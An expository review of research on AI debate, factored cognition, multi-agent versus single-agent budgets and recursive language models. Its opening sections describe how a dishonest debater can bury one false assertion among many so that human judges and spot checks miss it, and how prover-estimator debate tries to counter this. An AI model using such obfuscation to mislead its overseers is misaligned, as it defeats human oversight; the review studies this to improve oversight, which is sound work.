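Together, A and "A implies F" prove F, which is false, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. The debater can defend "A implies F" in the same way. There are now four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

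After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, so each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If each judge sees one assertion and estimates its probability perfectly, every assertion passes, and the weakest-link rule accepts a claim that is certainly false. Someone who could check fifty of the assertions with certainty would find the false one only about 5 per cent of the time.

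Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so rejecting all such arguments would not solve the problem. Two honest physics arguments already had around 30 nodes when the debaters had opened less than half of each tree. The judge often needed to be 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to give a short argument that a layperson can check.

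Barnes explained in reply to a question that the equivalent in amplification is a division that includes questions the model cannot answer. The person at the top cannot always tell such a division from a good one without working through all of it. This can happen even when everyone is honest. An orchestrator might ask a thousand subagents to look for security holes in one file each. If every subagent reports finding none, and each report is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the program may still be unsafe.

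Barnes and Christiano had only physics examples, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to check, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The more recent *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that requires less of the critic. A prover model answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator model then gives probabilities that reflect how the subclaims depend on one another. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round, the prover gains if it is right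 about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the error in the estimate. The protocol measures that error by comparing the estimate with the estimator's own answers about the next set of subclaims or, in the last round, with a human judgment.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. The prover could gain only by finding a subclaim for which 10 per cent is badly wrong, and it can't do this any better than the estimator can.

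A prover that tells the truth can still win. If the estimator gives a false probability for the main claim, it must either contradict itself when it starts giving honest probabilities in later rounds or disagree with the human at the end. Rewards increase each round, so the prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

The proof that honest provers win assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs every one of q subclaims to be true, ρ can be as large as q, so Ought's weakest-link rule makes a claim less stable with every step added to its tree.

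A small ρ also reduces the number of training debates needed before the models get a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρᵈ for an argument with d levels, so with five levels it is about a thousand for ρ = 4 and a hundred thousand for ρ = 10.

False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the protocol errs toward rejecting arguments when its assumption fails. This means it also rejects true arguments if the prover can find only unstable ones. It therefore does not distinguish honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, which was the original difficulty.

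The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, not to each verdict. The estimator's workload grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof constructs a good estimator by using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find one some other way. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

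Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They suggest that debaters could prove precise mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step invalidates the result, in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The debaters would then debate only uncertain conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

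## One agent against several on the same budget

Language model agents could delegate work before anyone had shown that delegation helped them. In early 2023, the team that later became METR tested GPT-4 with a program that let the model run commands and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The team was measuring how much the model could do unsupervised, not whether using copies improved its performance.

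In an online discussion that year, one participant said they had not found a fair, uncontrived task on which starting a separate process for a subproblem clearly beat using a single well-prompted model. Someone suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and does worse without certain parts of its supporting software. But supporting software can help without dividing a task among workers. Another participant gave even odds that dividing a task among workers who do not see the whole of it would one day help about as much as letting a model reason in writing before it answers.

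### Why a raw gain proves little

Companies have since reported large gains from delegation, such as Anthropic's 90.2 per cent. But several agents usually do more computation than one, which can improve results even if the task isn't divided among them. Suppose an agent solves 30 per cent of tasks in one attempt, and a test can identify correct solutions. Three independent attempts will then include a correct solution about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). An orchestrator with three subagents could therefore double the single agent's score to 60 per cent and still do worse than three agents that each tried the whole task.

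A matched-budget comparison removes this advantage by letting one agent and several agents use the same total computation. The experimenter has to decide what counts toward that total. If five subagents each read the same 10,000-token brief, they process 50,000 tokens before starting work, and a count of reasoning tokens alone would leave these out. The experimenter also has to check how much the agents used, because an agent with a limit of 10,000 tokens may stop after 1,000.

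A raw gain, unadjusted for compute, is enough for the amplification scheme, because distillation then trains a model to produce the improved answers with less compute. But it is weak evidence for factored cognition, since repeated attempts and a vote might have produced the same gain without dividing the task.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some discussion between subagents. The study tested 260 combinations, using six benchmarks and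 nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a centralised team | Relative change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
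| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralised teams did best on web searches and office tasks, where they beat the single agent by 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks there.

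The logs may explain why the results varied so much. To build a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one subagent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and another the effects on its operations. A single agent had to study these in turn and covered none of them in depth.

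The PlanCraft result shows that using a team where none is needed hurts performance. An orchestrator that can decide not to delegate could have built the wall itself. Kim and colleagues also used identical prompts without tuning them for each model, so better instructions might have reduced the losses.

They conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks, and they call this their most robust finding. The rule held for 94 per cent of the model and benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But their statistical model supports it less firmly than they suggest. The term that measures whether a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents is no longer significant once they account for having only six kinds of task. The single-agent score itself stays significant, but this shows only that teams do better on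 tasks where single agents do better. Also, single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet an orchestrator helped greatly on one and hurt on the other.

### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues capped every arrangement at the same total number of reasoning rounds, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for each. Yet single agents averaged 7.2 turns, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. They also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams. Both solved about 46 per cent of the tasks overall, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure.

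If so, the losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, because the teams did worse with more computation. But the gain on Finance Agent may then come partly from the extra computation and not only from the division of work.

The study's error amplification factors are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors do not measure how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Single agents already failed more than half the time, so independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers.

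Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor, which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their overall success rates, it is 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams, so an orchestrator's checks prevented most of the extra failures, but the team was still no more reliable than one agent. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself once the statistical model included measures such as efficiency.

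Another experiment bears on whether a weaker node can direct stronger ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents outperformed those with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents in all three model families. With Claude models, the teams with a weak orchestrator scored 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a team of strong models only. With OpenAI and Google models, however, the mixed teams did worse than the all-strong ones. The orchestrators also had no reason to suspect their subagents of deception, and a weak overseer would find it harder to manage subagents that might deceive it.

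### Multi-hop questions with equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied questions that require chaining several facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director. The agents had no tools. The budget counted only thinking tokens (the text a model produces while reasoning), not prompts or final answers.

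A single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. In a sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, each step got an equal share of the budget, and an aggregator used the results to write the answer. Other teams solved subtasks in parallel, debated, took roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, or answered separately and let a judge choose. The table shows average accuracy across two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

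| Budget in thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the best average at every budget of 500 tokens or more, though its lead over the best teams was tiny at 10,000. Teams did better in some individual tests. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 44.4 per cent and the single agent 41.3. Prompting the single agent to think longer made almost no difference there.

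These budgets were upper limits, and single agents often stopped far below them. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single Qwen agent used 1,462 and got 27.1 per cent right, while the team whose members answered separately used 6,230 and got 24.5 per cent right. For a buyer, the single agent is clearly the better choice. But the result does not show how well a single agent would do if it used as many tokens as the team, for example by making several attempts.

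Tran and Kiela also examined individual answers. On MuSiQue, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The team tended to follow more leads and drift from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final answer did not.

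### Token counts and wording

Some of the teams' apparent gains came from how Google's interface handles budgets. Google describes the budget setting for Gemini models as a guide, not a strict limit. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a requested budget of 100 tokens, the single agent used an average of 84 thinking tokens and the sequential team used 320, according to the interface's counts. The team scored higher at that setting, 39.3 per cent against 30.8, but the two were not compared on a matched budget.

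The reported token counts may be misleading. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, but only about 359 tokens of reasoning were visible, compared with about 977 for the sequential team. Since nobody outside Google could tell how much computation either had used, Tran and Kiela compared systems by requested budget.

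Tran and Kiela also tested whether the wording of the benchmark questions mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Flash completely rewrote the MuSiQue questions, the single agent's score at 1,000 tokens rose from 33.1 to 35.8 per cent and the sequential team's from 28.7 to 30.8. Simple word substitutions lowered both scores slightly. The single agent stayed ahead in either case. Tran and Kiela take these changes as a sign that models may have memorised the original questions during training. It seems at least as likely that the rewriting made awkward questions clearer, since memorisation should make familiar wording easier.

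The prompts gave every worker in the sequential and parallel-subtask teams the original question as well as its own part. The experiment measured how much was lost by dividing the reasoning and passing on results, but none of the subtasks was self-contained in the sense of the factored cognition hypothesis.

### What the information argument proves

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team passes on. If the team computes M from C, then

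I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The result is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For example, suppose an accident had one of four equally likely causes, two mechanical and two human, and a report shows which one it was. If a subagent reads the report and tells the orchestrator only whether the cause was mechanical or human, the orchestrator has to guess between two causes and will be right half the time.

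The best possible use of C must also be at least as accurate as the best possible use of M. A single agent that holds C can compute the same messages and apply whatever rule the team would have applied to them, so it can always get the same answer as the team and may be able to do better.

The argument is correct, but it ignores the budget because it compares ideal reasoners that extract everything their inputs contain without using any compute. A product of two large primes contains all the information needed to find both, yet finding them can be infeasible for any computer. Written reasoning helps a model by making the answer easier to compute. The same theorem would imply that it doesn't help, because the text adds no information about the answer beyond what the question and the model already contain. Dividing a question might also make the answer easier to compute, but experiments are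 needed to find out.

The inequality also assumes the team had only C to work with. If subagents read other documents D, M depends on both C and D, and may contain more information about the answer than C does. Suppose five subagents each read a different 150,000-token archive and write a short report. A single agent with a 200,000-token window cannot hold all 750,000 tokens. It could read the archives one after another, but it would have to summarize what it had read, and its summaries would lose information just as the subagents' reports do.

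### When the single agent uses its context badly

A model may also fail to use what its context contains. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version C̃. The theorem guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but C̃ may be less informative than M. They therefore predict that teams will catch up with the single agent as degradation increases.

To test this, the researchers damaged the reasoning that Qwen wrote before answering. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team on MuSiQue by 24.3 to 21.7 per cent, but when they replaced 70 per cent, the team led by 22.5 to 20.0. The team had a smaller lead when they masked 70 per cent of the words. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70 per cent of the words or added 30 irrelevant sentences.

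The prediction held only when the damage was severe. Overlooking a fact in a long document is a different problem from working with notes that are mostly random words, so the experiment gives little idea of when a team would do better on ordinary long inputs. The team may have coped better because each step produced a short result before the next one began, which limited how far the damage could spread.

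### When adding agents must fail

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, do include a budget. They define budgeted synergy as a team beating the best single agent with the same total budget. In their main model, agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Groups of b agents send their votes to a node, which passes the majority vote up to the next layer, and so on to the top.

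If an agent is right with probability p, its edge over a coin toss is 2p − 1. An agent that is right 55 per cent of the time has an edge of 0.1. When the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by about

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)a)

Here a is the gain from an independent majority vote, which is 1.5 for groups of three. The correlation ρ is the probability that a group's voters act as a single voter, so voting adds nothing. The fidelity γ is the share of the edge that remains after a message is passed on. A message that reverses the verdict 5 per cent of the time has a γ of 0.9.

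If α is 1 or less, the edge shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so a deep tree performs close to chance however many agents it has. If α is above 1, the edge grows in proportion to Nˢ until it reaches a ceiling. Here N is the number of agents at the bottom and s = log α / log b. A single agent's edge is assumed to grow in proportion to xᵝ, where x is its computation. A tree can therefore beat a single agent on the same budget only if s is greater than β.

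With groups of three, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.26, and s is about 0.21. If each agent is right 55 per cent of the time, 81 agents in a four-layer tree are right about 62 per cent of the time. Leaving out the computation used for messages, a single agent with 81 times the computation would be less accurate than the tree if β = 0.1, at 58 per cent, but more accurate if β = 0.3, at 69 per cent.

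If the correlation rises to 0.8, the gain per layer falls to 0.99, and the 81 agents are right 54.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. With these groups and messages, a deep tree fails whenever the correlation is above about 0.78. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model, though they measured errors in numerical estimates, not votes.

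Liu and colleagues also show that extra layers help only when one node cannot read every report. Otherwise, a central node that reads them all can do at least as well as any hierarchy that condenses them on the way up. A window of 200,000 tokens can hold 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each, so a second layer is unnecessary for many teams. A chain that only passes a verdict along does worse. If each handover keeps 90 per cent of the edge (γ = 0.9), ten handovers leave 35 per cent of it. Such a chain can still help if each worker adds new evidence.

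Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations that follow their model's assumptions, not with language models. The main model describes repeated judgments on one question. If three subagents separately study a transit plan's costs, ridership and risks, a majority vote over their reports makes no sense. Liu and colleagues suggest representing such roles with different values for correlation and message quality, but those values would not show whether the division of the plan was sensible. The model is more useful for deciding how many agents should check the same step.

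### An answer to the 2023 challenge

Finance Agent meets the terms of the 2023 challenge fairly well. It tests the work of an entry-level financial analyst, which does not seem contrived to favour delegation, and all four kinds of team beat the single agent by a wide margin. The participant said that no such task was known, and there is now at least one, though the comparison used single agents and prompts from 2025.

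It is less clear how much of these gains would remain if a single agent had the same budget as the team. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, that comparisons with equal computation cast doubt on whether some reported gains come from how the team is organised. The multi-hop results support that doubt for questions a model can answer without looking anything up. They do not rule out a gain when subagents search different sources, which is where the teams on Finance Agent had their advantage.

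The prediction about hidden context is still largely untested. Kim and colleagues varied which agents could communicate, but not how much a subagent knew about the larger task. MAKER's workers solved a million-step puzzle without seeing most of its history, but the researchers had divided it for them, and the puzzle was arguably contrived. A more direct test would run Tran and Kiela's parallel-subtask team twice on the same budget, once as before and once with the original question removed from the workers' prompts. The difference in accuracy would measure how much accuracy the team loses when its subtasks have to be self-contained.

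## Reading more text than one worker can hold

A matched-budget comparison assumes that a single agent could do the whole job. When the input is longer than the context window, no agent can read all of it, so the system has to divide the text. The important question is then how much the system loses by dividing it.

### Book summaries in 2021

OpenAI faced this problem when its models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Christiano, who had proposed amplification, was one of the team's two managers.

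A simple program cut each book into sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of seven, 100,000 words become about 14,300, then 2,040, then 290. For each section, the model also received as many summaries of earlier sections as would fit, so the subtasks were not completely self-contained.

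People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, and later chose the better of two summaries it had produced. To judge a second-level summary, a person read only the dozen or so short summaries it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) adds that the method also benefits readers, who can trace a statement in the final summary back down the tree to a passage in the book.

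For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had never seen. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. On average, the model did much worse than people, but a little over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, about the average for a human summary, and over 15 per cent got a 5.

These results predate models that can read a whole novel at once. GPT-5, released in 2025, has a window of 272,000 tokens, enough for two 100,000-word novels. But any system that reads in pieces can still fail in the ways these summaries did.

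### What the summaries lost

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. A model summarizing only that passage wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A judge one level up would have seen the marriage proposal in the lower-level summary and had no reason to object to a new summary that repeated it. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step because mistakes from every level accumulated.

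Wu and colleagues also found that the summaries often read like lists of events. One version, trained only by imitation, mentioned a woman called Laura and her cancer diagnosis in its summary of Barack Obama's memoir without explaining why she mattered. Randomly moving the points where the program cut the text also changed the summaries significantly.

Wu and colleagues suspected that some losses were unavoidable. A detail in a mystery may become important only many chapters later. Love or resentment may be a main theme of a book but build up through signs that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

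The study was also an early test of amplification, with a fixed way of dividing the task. Models trained only on the start of each book, up to the first second-level summary, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but amplification also requires further training to bring further gains, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The study did not include the distillation step, which would have required a model that could read a whole book at once.

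### Keeping the text outside the window

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose how to divide the text. The method works like this:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python programming environment. The main model sees only its length, a short excerpt from the beginning and instructions for getting at the rest.
2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text, searches it or cuts it into slices.
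3. That code can call a model on any slice and store the answers in other variables.
4. The main model sees only the beginning of whatever the code prints. It then writes more code, and repeats this as often as it needs to.
5. When the model puts a value in a variable called Final, the software returns that value as the answer.

Suppose the input is a list of 3,000 questions, one per line, and the user wants to know how many ask for a place. The model might write:

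```
lines = prompt.split("\n")
counts = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    part = "\n".join(lines[i:i+100])
    counts.append(int(ask_model("How many of these ask for a place?", part)))
Final = sum(counts)
```

This code starts thirty workers, each of which reads a hundred lines and returns a number. The main model never reads the list, because the variable holding it works as one of Ought's pointers.

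An orchestrator like Anthropic's has to write a brief for each subagent, which limits how many it can start. Here a loop in the code can start thousands of calls, or one for every pair of lines. The final answer can also be longer than the model's context window, because the code can assemble it from pieces.

### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table gives scores out of 100 and average cost per task, from a 2026 revision of their paper. One level of recursion means the main model can call other models. With two levels, those models get their own programming environments and can make calls too.

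| | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions on 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Counting labels (131,000) | Comparing pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Text in a variable, no calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
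| One level of recursion | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

For the code and document questions, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model's context window. A program can search a thousand documents for a name, and the model then needs to read only a few passages. OpenCode, a coding agent that used GPT-5 with the documents in a file, scored 94.0 on the research questions, higher than any recursive version.

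Calls to other models mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every line. In the label task, called OOLONG, a system has to work out what kind of thing each question asks for and then count or compare the kinds. Code alone can't do this, so without calls the system had to rely on keywords and did worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly. OOLONG-Pairs, the task in the last column, asks about combinations of entries. The text fit easily in GPT-5's context window, but GPT-5 got almost nothing right, so a text that fits in the window can still be too much for the model to use.

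The methods had different budgets. On the label task, one level of recursion cost about three times as much as reading directly, and a single agent might also have improved with three attempts, though more attempts would probably not have raised a score of 0.1 by much. The typical recursive run was cheaper than a direct call, but a few runs that took a long time to reach an answer raised the average. The compaction agent was also at a disadvantage because it wrote its summaries with GPT-5-nano, a still smaller model. There were only 50 label tasks and 20 pair tasks, so small differences between depths mean little.

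The experiments also suggest that GPT-5.2 often needed people to tell it how to divide a problem, even when a good division existed. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, it scored 38.7 by itself and 50.6 as a recursive model. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 65.6. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0 to 5.6, and recursion with hints raised it to 32.0. Training may reduce the need for hints, as it improved a small model's use of recursion.

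### When a second level of recursion hurts

In March, Wang (2026, *Think, But Don't Overthink*) repeated part of the study with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang used label counting and a simple search task in which the system has to find a phrase or number hidden in unrelated text.

| | Search, DeepSeek | Search, Kimi | Labels, DeepSeek | Labels, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
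| One level | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Two levels | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The second level lowered three of the four scores and greatly increased the time taken. DeepSeek's average time on the search task rose from 3.6 seconds with direct reading to 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two.

Wang found three causes in the logs. Sometimes the system gave an answer that didn't come from the document. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a document, DeepSeek listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics but not the ones in the document. Kimi sometimes returned the code that would print the answer instead of the answer. In other runs, the system kept checking results it already had. In one run, it spent over twelve minutes labelling and recounting a list.

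The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks in the table. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 samples, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three answers, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's zero for direct reading is misleading too, because the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations where the scoring program expected a fixed format. The comparison with that zero therefore doesn't show that one level of recursion helped DeepSeek count labels. Wang's label tasks were also at most half as long as those of Zhang and colleagues, and Kimi handled them well without dividing the text.

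Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of depth depends on the model. GPT-5 improved with each level on the pair task. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, a second level lowered the label score from 48 to 26 but raised the score on the research questions from 44.7 to 68. Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen's losses on syntax errors in its code. With a second level, workers can also write code, so they can make the same errors as the main model.

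### What recursion can save

Even a short input can lead to reasoning too long for the context window. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study how recursion helps with this.

One of their tasks is to decide whether the next player can force a win in Go on a four-by-four board. The model starts with a frame, a separate piece of text containing the position. To evaluate a move, it writes a call containing the resulting position. The software pauses the first frame and opens another for the new position, which may lead to further calls. The frames form a call stack, and the model sees only the one at the top. When it has settled a position, it returns "Win" or "Lose". The software deletes that frame and adds the result to the frame below, where the model continues.

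The recursive model can therefore search thousands of positions while reading very little at any one time. It never had to read more than 54 tokens at once, compared with 16,356 for a model that wrote out the whole search and 595 for one that deleted and summarised its work as it went along. All three models were small, and Yang and colleagues trained them from scratch on the same searches. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search correctly 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 and 5.6 per cent for the other two, respectively.

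They also prove what each method could achieve with an ideal model. Let S be the size of the window, which must be at least as long as the input:

| Method | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One continuous text | At least those that take about S steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about S units of memory |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to 2^(cS) steps, for any constant c |

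The last row is possible because a frame needs only the input and a record of which part of the computation it is working on. That record can be short, since numbering a million steps takes only seven digits. One frame can request the result of step 1,000,000, which depends on the result of step 999,999, and so on. This helps most on problems where the reasoning is very long but each part has a short result, such as searching through a game or testing combinations of assumptions in a logic puzzle.

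Like Ought's observation about Turing machines, the theorem covers every computable problem but doesn't help a model find a useful way to divide one. The stack may also have to be a million frames deep, and unless the system saves its results, it may repeat the same calls many times.

The practical systems use one to three levels of recursion, and in this theory a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than summarising. Yet Zhang and colleagues' system did far better than compaction on the pair task. The two results are compatible because the theory assumes ideal models that can use everything in their window. The text of the pair task fitted in GPT-5's window, so compaction had little to discard, but GPT-5 still could not work out the pairs. The recursive system probably did better because each call had less to read and the code kept track of the results. The theory also assumes that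 the input fits in the window, so it does not cover the research questions. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion cannot make a frame shorter than the text it has to read. For a book or an archive, the benefit comes from storing the text outside the window.

Their frames are not always self-contained, either. In an experiment with logic puzzles, every frame also contained the original problem. The model solved 64 per cent of puzzles harder than those it had trained on, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

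### When it helps to see less

Dividing a task can also change what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The innermost frame returns 4, the next squares it to get 16 and returns 6, and the outer one adds 1 to get 7. One model saw the entire written solution at every step, while the other saw only the current frame.

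Both models were nearly perfect on solutions up to 595 tokens long, the limit in training. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the model that saw only the current frame was right 99.3 per cent of the time, and the other 24.5 per cent. Beyond five times the training limit, they scored 76.4 and 9.7 per cent, respectively.

The model that saw everything had more ways to get the right answer for the wrong reason. In one test, the researchers arranged the training examples so that the final answer always equalled a number returned deep inside the calculation. They then broke this link. The model that saw everything gave that number 92.7 per cent of the time and was right 7 per cent of the time. The other model, which couldn't see the number, was right 87.3 per cent of the time.

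This is a reason to prefer self-contained subtasks even when the window is large enough for the whole problem. The benefit has a condition, however. If x is the full text, Π(x) the part that a worker can see and f(x) the right answer to its subtask, there must be a rule g with

f(x) = g(Π(x))

The part a worker sees must be enough to determine the answer. This is true of arithmetic, since 4 squared is the same in every calculation, but it was not true of the passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, where the meaning of "hand" depended on the rest of the chapter.

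### Which questions survive

A long text can be split among workers to answer a question if each worker can reduce its section to a short note without seeing the other sections, and the notes together are enough to answer the question. Counting labels meets both conditions. For example, if the text is a list of questions and the user wants to know how many ask for a place, each question can be labeled without reading the one before it, and adding the counts from thirty sections gives the answer.

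Even so, the answer may be wrong. Suppose the workers mislabel 30 of the 3,000 questions, and each mistake is equally likely to raise or lower the count by one. The total will typically be off by four or five, and exactly right only about one time in seven. OOLONG multiplies the marks for a numerical answer by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a total that is off by four gets about a third of the marks. A low score therefore doesn't mean that dividing the work failed. It is easier to tell whether more lines ask for places than for people, unless the two counts are close.

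Suppose in chapter 3 of a novel, a country doctor jokes at dinner that he has never lost a patient he liked. The guests laugh and change the subject. In chapter 30, his housekeeper finds proof that he poisoned his wife. A reader asks when the book first hints at his guilt.

The worker who summarises chapter 3 reports the dinner and the harvest but has no reason to keep the joke, and the worker who summarises chapter 30 reports the proof without having seen the joke. Whoever combines the summaries can't connect the two. If three rounds of summarising each keep a seventh of the words, only one word in 343 survives, and a joke that seems unimportant is less likely to survive than the murder. OpenAI gave workers the summaries of earlier sections, but that doesn't help here because the worker on chapter 3 needs information from a later chapter. Ought's judges had a similar problem on a smaller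 scale when the evidence was scattered through a film review.

A system that keeps the original text can reread it. Once the main model has the fact of the poisoning from chapter 30, it can send each chapter to a worker with instructions to look for anything the doctor says that would sound different if he had killed his wife. The worker with chapter 3 can now find the joke because its brief includes that fact. The question can therefore be answered even when the text is split into chunks, but only on a second reading.

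That works when the main model can specify what to look for. It could have workers rate the resentment in every scene to detect whether it grows slowly, but it would first have to have identified resentment as a possible theme. None of the four tasks in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison involves this kind of interpretation, and they say researchers have done little to test more natural uses of long texts.

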